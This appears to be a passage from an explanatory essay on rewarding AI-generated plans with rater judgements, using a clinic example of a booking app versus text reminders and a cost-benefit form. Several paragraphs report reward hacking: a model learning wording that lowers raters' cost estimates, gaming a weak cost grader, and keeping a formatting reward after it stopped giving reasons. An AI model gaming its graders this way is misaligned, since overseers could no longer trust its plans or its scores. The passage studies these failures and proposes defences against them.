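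Mathematical complexity also tended to mislead the experts. Wen and colleagues selected pairs in which the more mathematically complex method had lost, and the experts often picked that method. Complex methods usually take more work to build, so this preference would favour plans that are harder to implement. But the experts were predicting only performance, so their mistake was overestimating the benefit rather than ignoring implementation costs. And because the complex method had lost in every selected pair, any preference for complexity would look like an error.

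Finally, the system predicted the results of 33 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out in Si's project. It got 21 of them right (63.6%). Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

Later work suggests that the predictor doesn't have to be large but does need training examples from the right field. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on results from language research. It was right on 77.1% of new pairs from that field, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. These scores also require the same answer in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. Mule and colleagues didn't compare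 their models with human experts.

Some versions learned to explain their predictions, but the explanations weren't always useful. One stopped producing reasons partway through training but still received the reward for correct formatting. In another, the explanation was sometimes that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

Outside AI research, experts can still predict outcomes better than language models. *Edustories* (2026) tested predictions about real cases from school classrooms. Human experts were right 57% to 64% of the time, compared with 46% to 58% for language models. The experts' most common mistake was to predict short-term success for cases that had failed. The same optimism would lead a rater to score a plan too highly.

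Another approach is to reward proposals for resembling research that people later published. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), experts compared proposals from a model trained this way with proposals based on published papers. They preferred each kind 25 times and judged 10 comparisons a tie. This is encouraging evidence about expert-judged quality, but nobody measured what either kind would cost to carry out.

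None of these predictors forecasts costs, so using them as the only source of reward could be harmful. Suppose a developer trained one on past clinic projects to predict which plan prevents more missed appointments. A perfect predictor would always choose the booking app, as a rater with *w* = 0 would. A second predictor could forecast costs, but it would have to learn from timesheets and invoices, which benchmark results don't include.

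### An example of a rating form

In Goel's study, experts scored each plan's usefulness from 1 to 10. The form below replaces that score with separate entries, filled in as a well-informed rater might for the clinic. It divides up the same total costs as before.

| Question | Booking app | Text reminders |
|---|---|---|
| What will the plan bring in over the first year, and who benefits? | $10,000, for the clinic | $7,000, for the clinic |
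| What will it take to carry out, and who does or pays for it? | $4,500: the clinic pays the supplier, and the receptionist transfers the records | $200: the manager writes the messages |
| What upkeep will it need in that year, and who bears it? | $3,000: the clinic pays for support, and the receptionist helps patients with the app | $1,700: the clinic pays for each message |
| What is the worst plausible failure, how likely is it, what would it cost, and who would bear that? | 10% chance of $5,000: the transfer fails, and the receptionist re-enters the records by hand | 10% chance of $1,000: wrong appointment times go out, and patients make wasted trips |
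| Which plan is better overall? | | ✓ |

Software can then do the arithmetic. The app comes to $10,000 − $4,500 − $3,000 − $500 = $2,000, where the $500 is 10% of $5,000. The reminders come to $7,000 − $200 − $1,700 − $100 = $5,000.

If training uses these totals, the rater no longer has to weigh costs against benefits, so underweighting can't affect the result. Using the totals matters because filling in the form may not change the rater's opinion. Students in Frederick's study listed advantages and disadvantages before choosing a stereo, but a reminder of what else the money could buy still swayed them.

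The last question is useful for research. A rater who enters these figures and still prefers the app either gives costs too little weight or has a reason the form doesn't cover, and researchers could ask a follow-up question to find out which. Because the form records the rater's estimate, researchers can tell underweighting from a low estimate, which they can't do with ordinary comparisons.

The entries about who bears each cost would show when a plan shifts work onto the receptionist. The arithmetic above counts a dollar of the receptionist's time the same as a dollar of the clinic's money. A developer who used the form would have to make that choice openly.

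### Raters who guess

Many raters have never transferred a patient record and would have to guess how much work it takes. Their guesses could still be useful, because people are often better at judging which of two tasks is bigger than how long either will take. The developers in METR's study, for instance, misjudged how AI affected their speed but could tell large tasks from small ones.

Random errors do less damage than errors that raters share. Suppose raters' estimates of the app's cost are right on average, with a standard deviation of $4,000, and their other figures are correct. The app would come out ahead for about 23% of raters, but averaging everyone's figures would put the reminders first. If instead all the raters underestimate the app's cost by more than $3,000, the app comes first no matter how many people fill in the form.

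The form should therefore let raters answer "I can't tell" and ask how they arrived at each figure, because a guess otherwise looks as precise as a measurement. A number based on another clinic's invoice deserves more weight than one based on the plan's description.

### AIs that learn to satisfy the form

An AI could learn which phrases lower raters' estimates, such as "your staff will need almost no training". Keeping the form secret wouldn't prevent this. In Goel's study, the model that wrote the plans had no access to the criteria, but during training it still learned to get high marks for cost efficiency from a grader that judged cost badly.

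Raters could take their cost figures from records of similar projects instead of from the plan, so that optimistic wording would do less to raise the AI's reward. A developer could also use an independent grader, as Goel did, and stop training when the grader's scores began to diverge from those used as the reward. As with a penalty on costs, someone would also need to check the trained AI's plans against their actual costs.

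### Whether the form favours timid plans

Three of the form's first four questions are about costs and risks, so raters might start to prefer plans that do very little. Ranking plans by net value doesn't favor small plans. If opening the clinic in the evenings brought in $30,000 and cost $20,000, it would rank first, with a net value of $10,000, although it costs ten times as much as the reminders.

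The risk is that raters will count costs more than once or too heavily. A rater who counted each dollar of cost as $1.28 or more would prefer the reminders to evening opening. The question about failure is the most likely to cause this mistake. If a rater ignored the 10% and subtracted the full $5,000, the app would appear to lose $2,500, and the rater would reject a plan that is better than doing nothing. Ghosh's "what if" question, which also made people imagine a failure, produced no clear improvement over asking no question, so this entry may be the first to drop if the form proves too long.

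The evidence on timidity is mixed. Goel's model wrote more complicated plans despite a guideline against waste, while Si's model converged on easy ideas when its reward depended on experiments that ran successfully. The difference may be that Goel's grader rewarded thoroughness without penalizing the complexity it added.

A fair test of the form would use plans that people have already carried out, with records of their costs and benefits. The set would need some expensive plans that were worth it and some that weren't. Researchers could randomly assign raters to the usual comparison, to the cost form, or to an equally long form about something else, such as writing style. If the unrelated form improved ratings as much as the cost form did, the benefit would come from slowing down, not from thinking about costs. If raters using the cost form rejected more of the expensive plans that had been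 worth it, the form would have made them too cautious.
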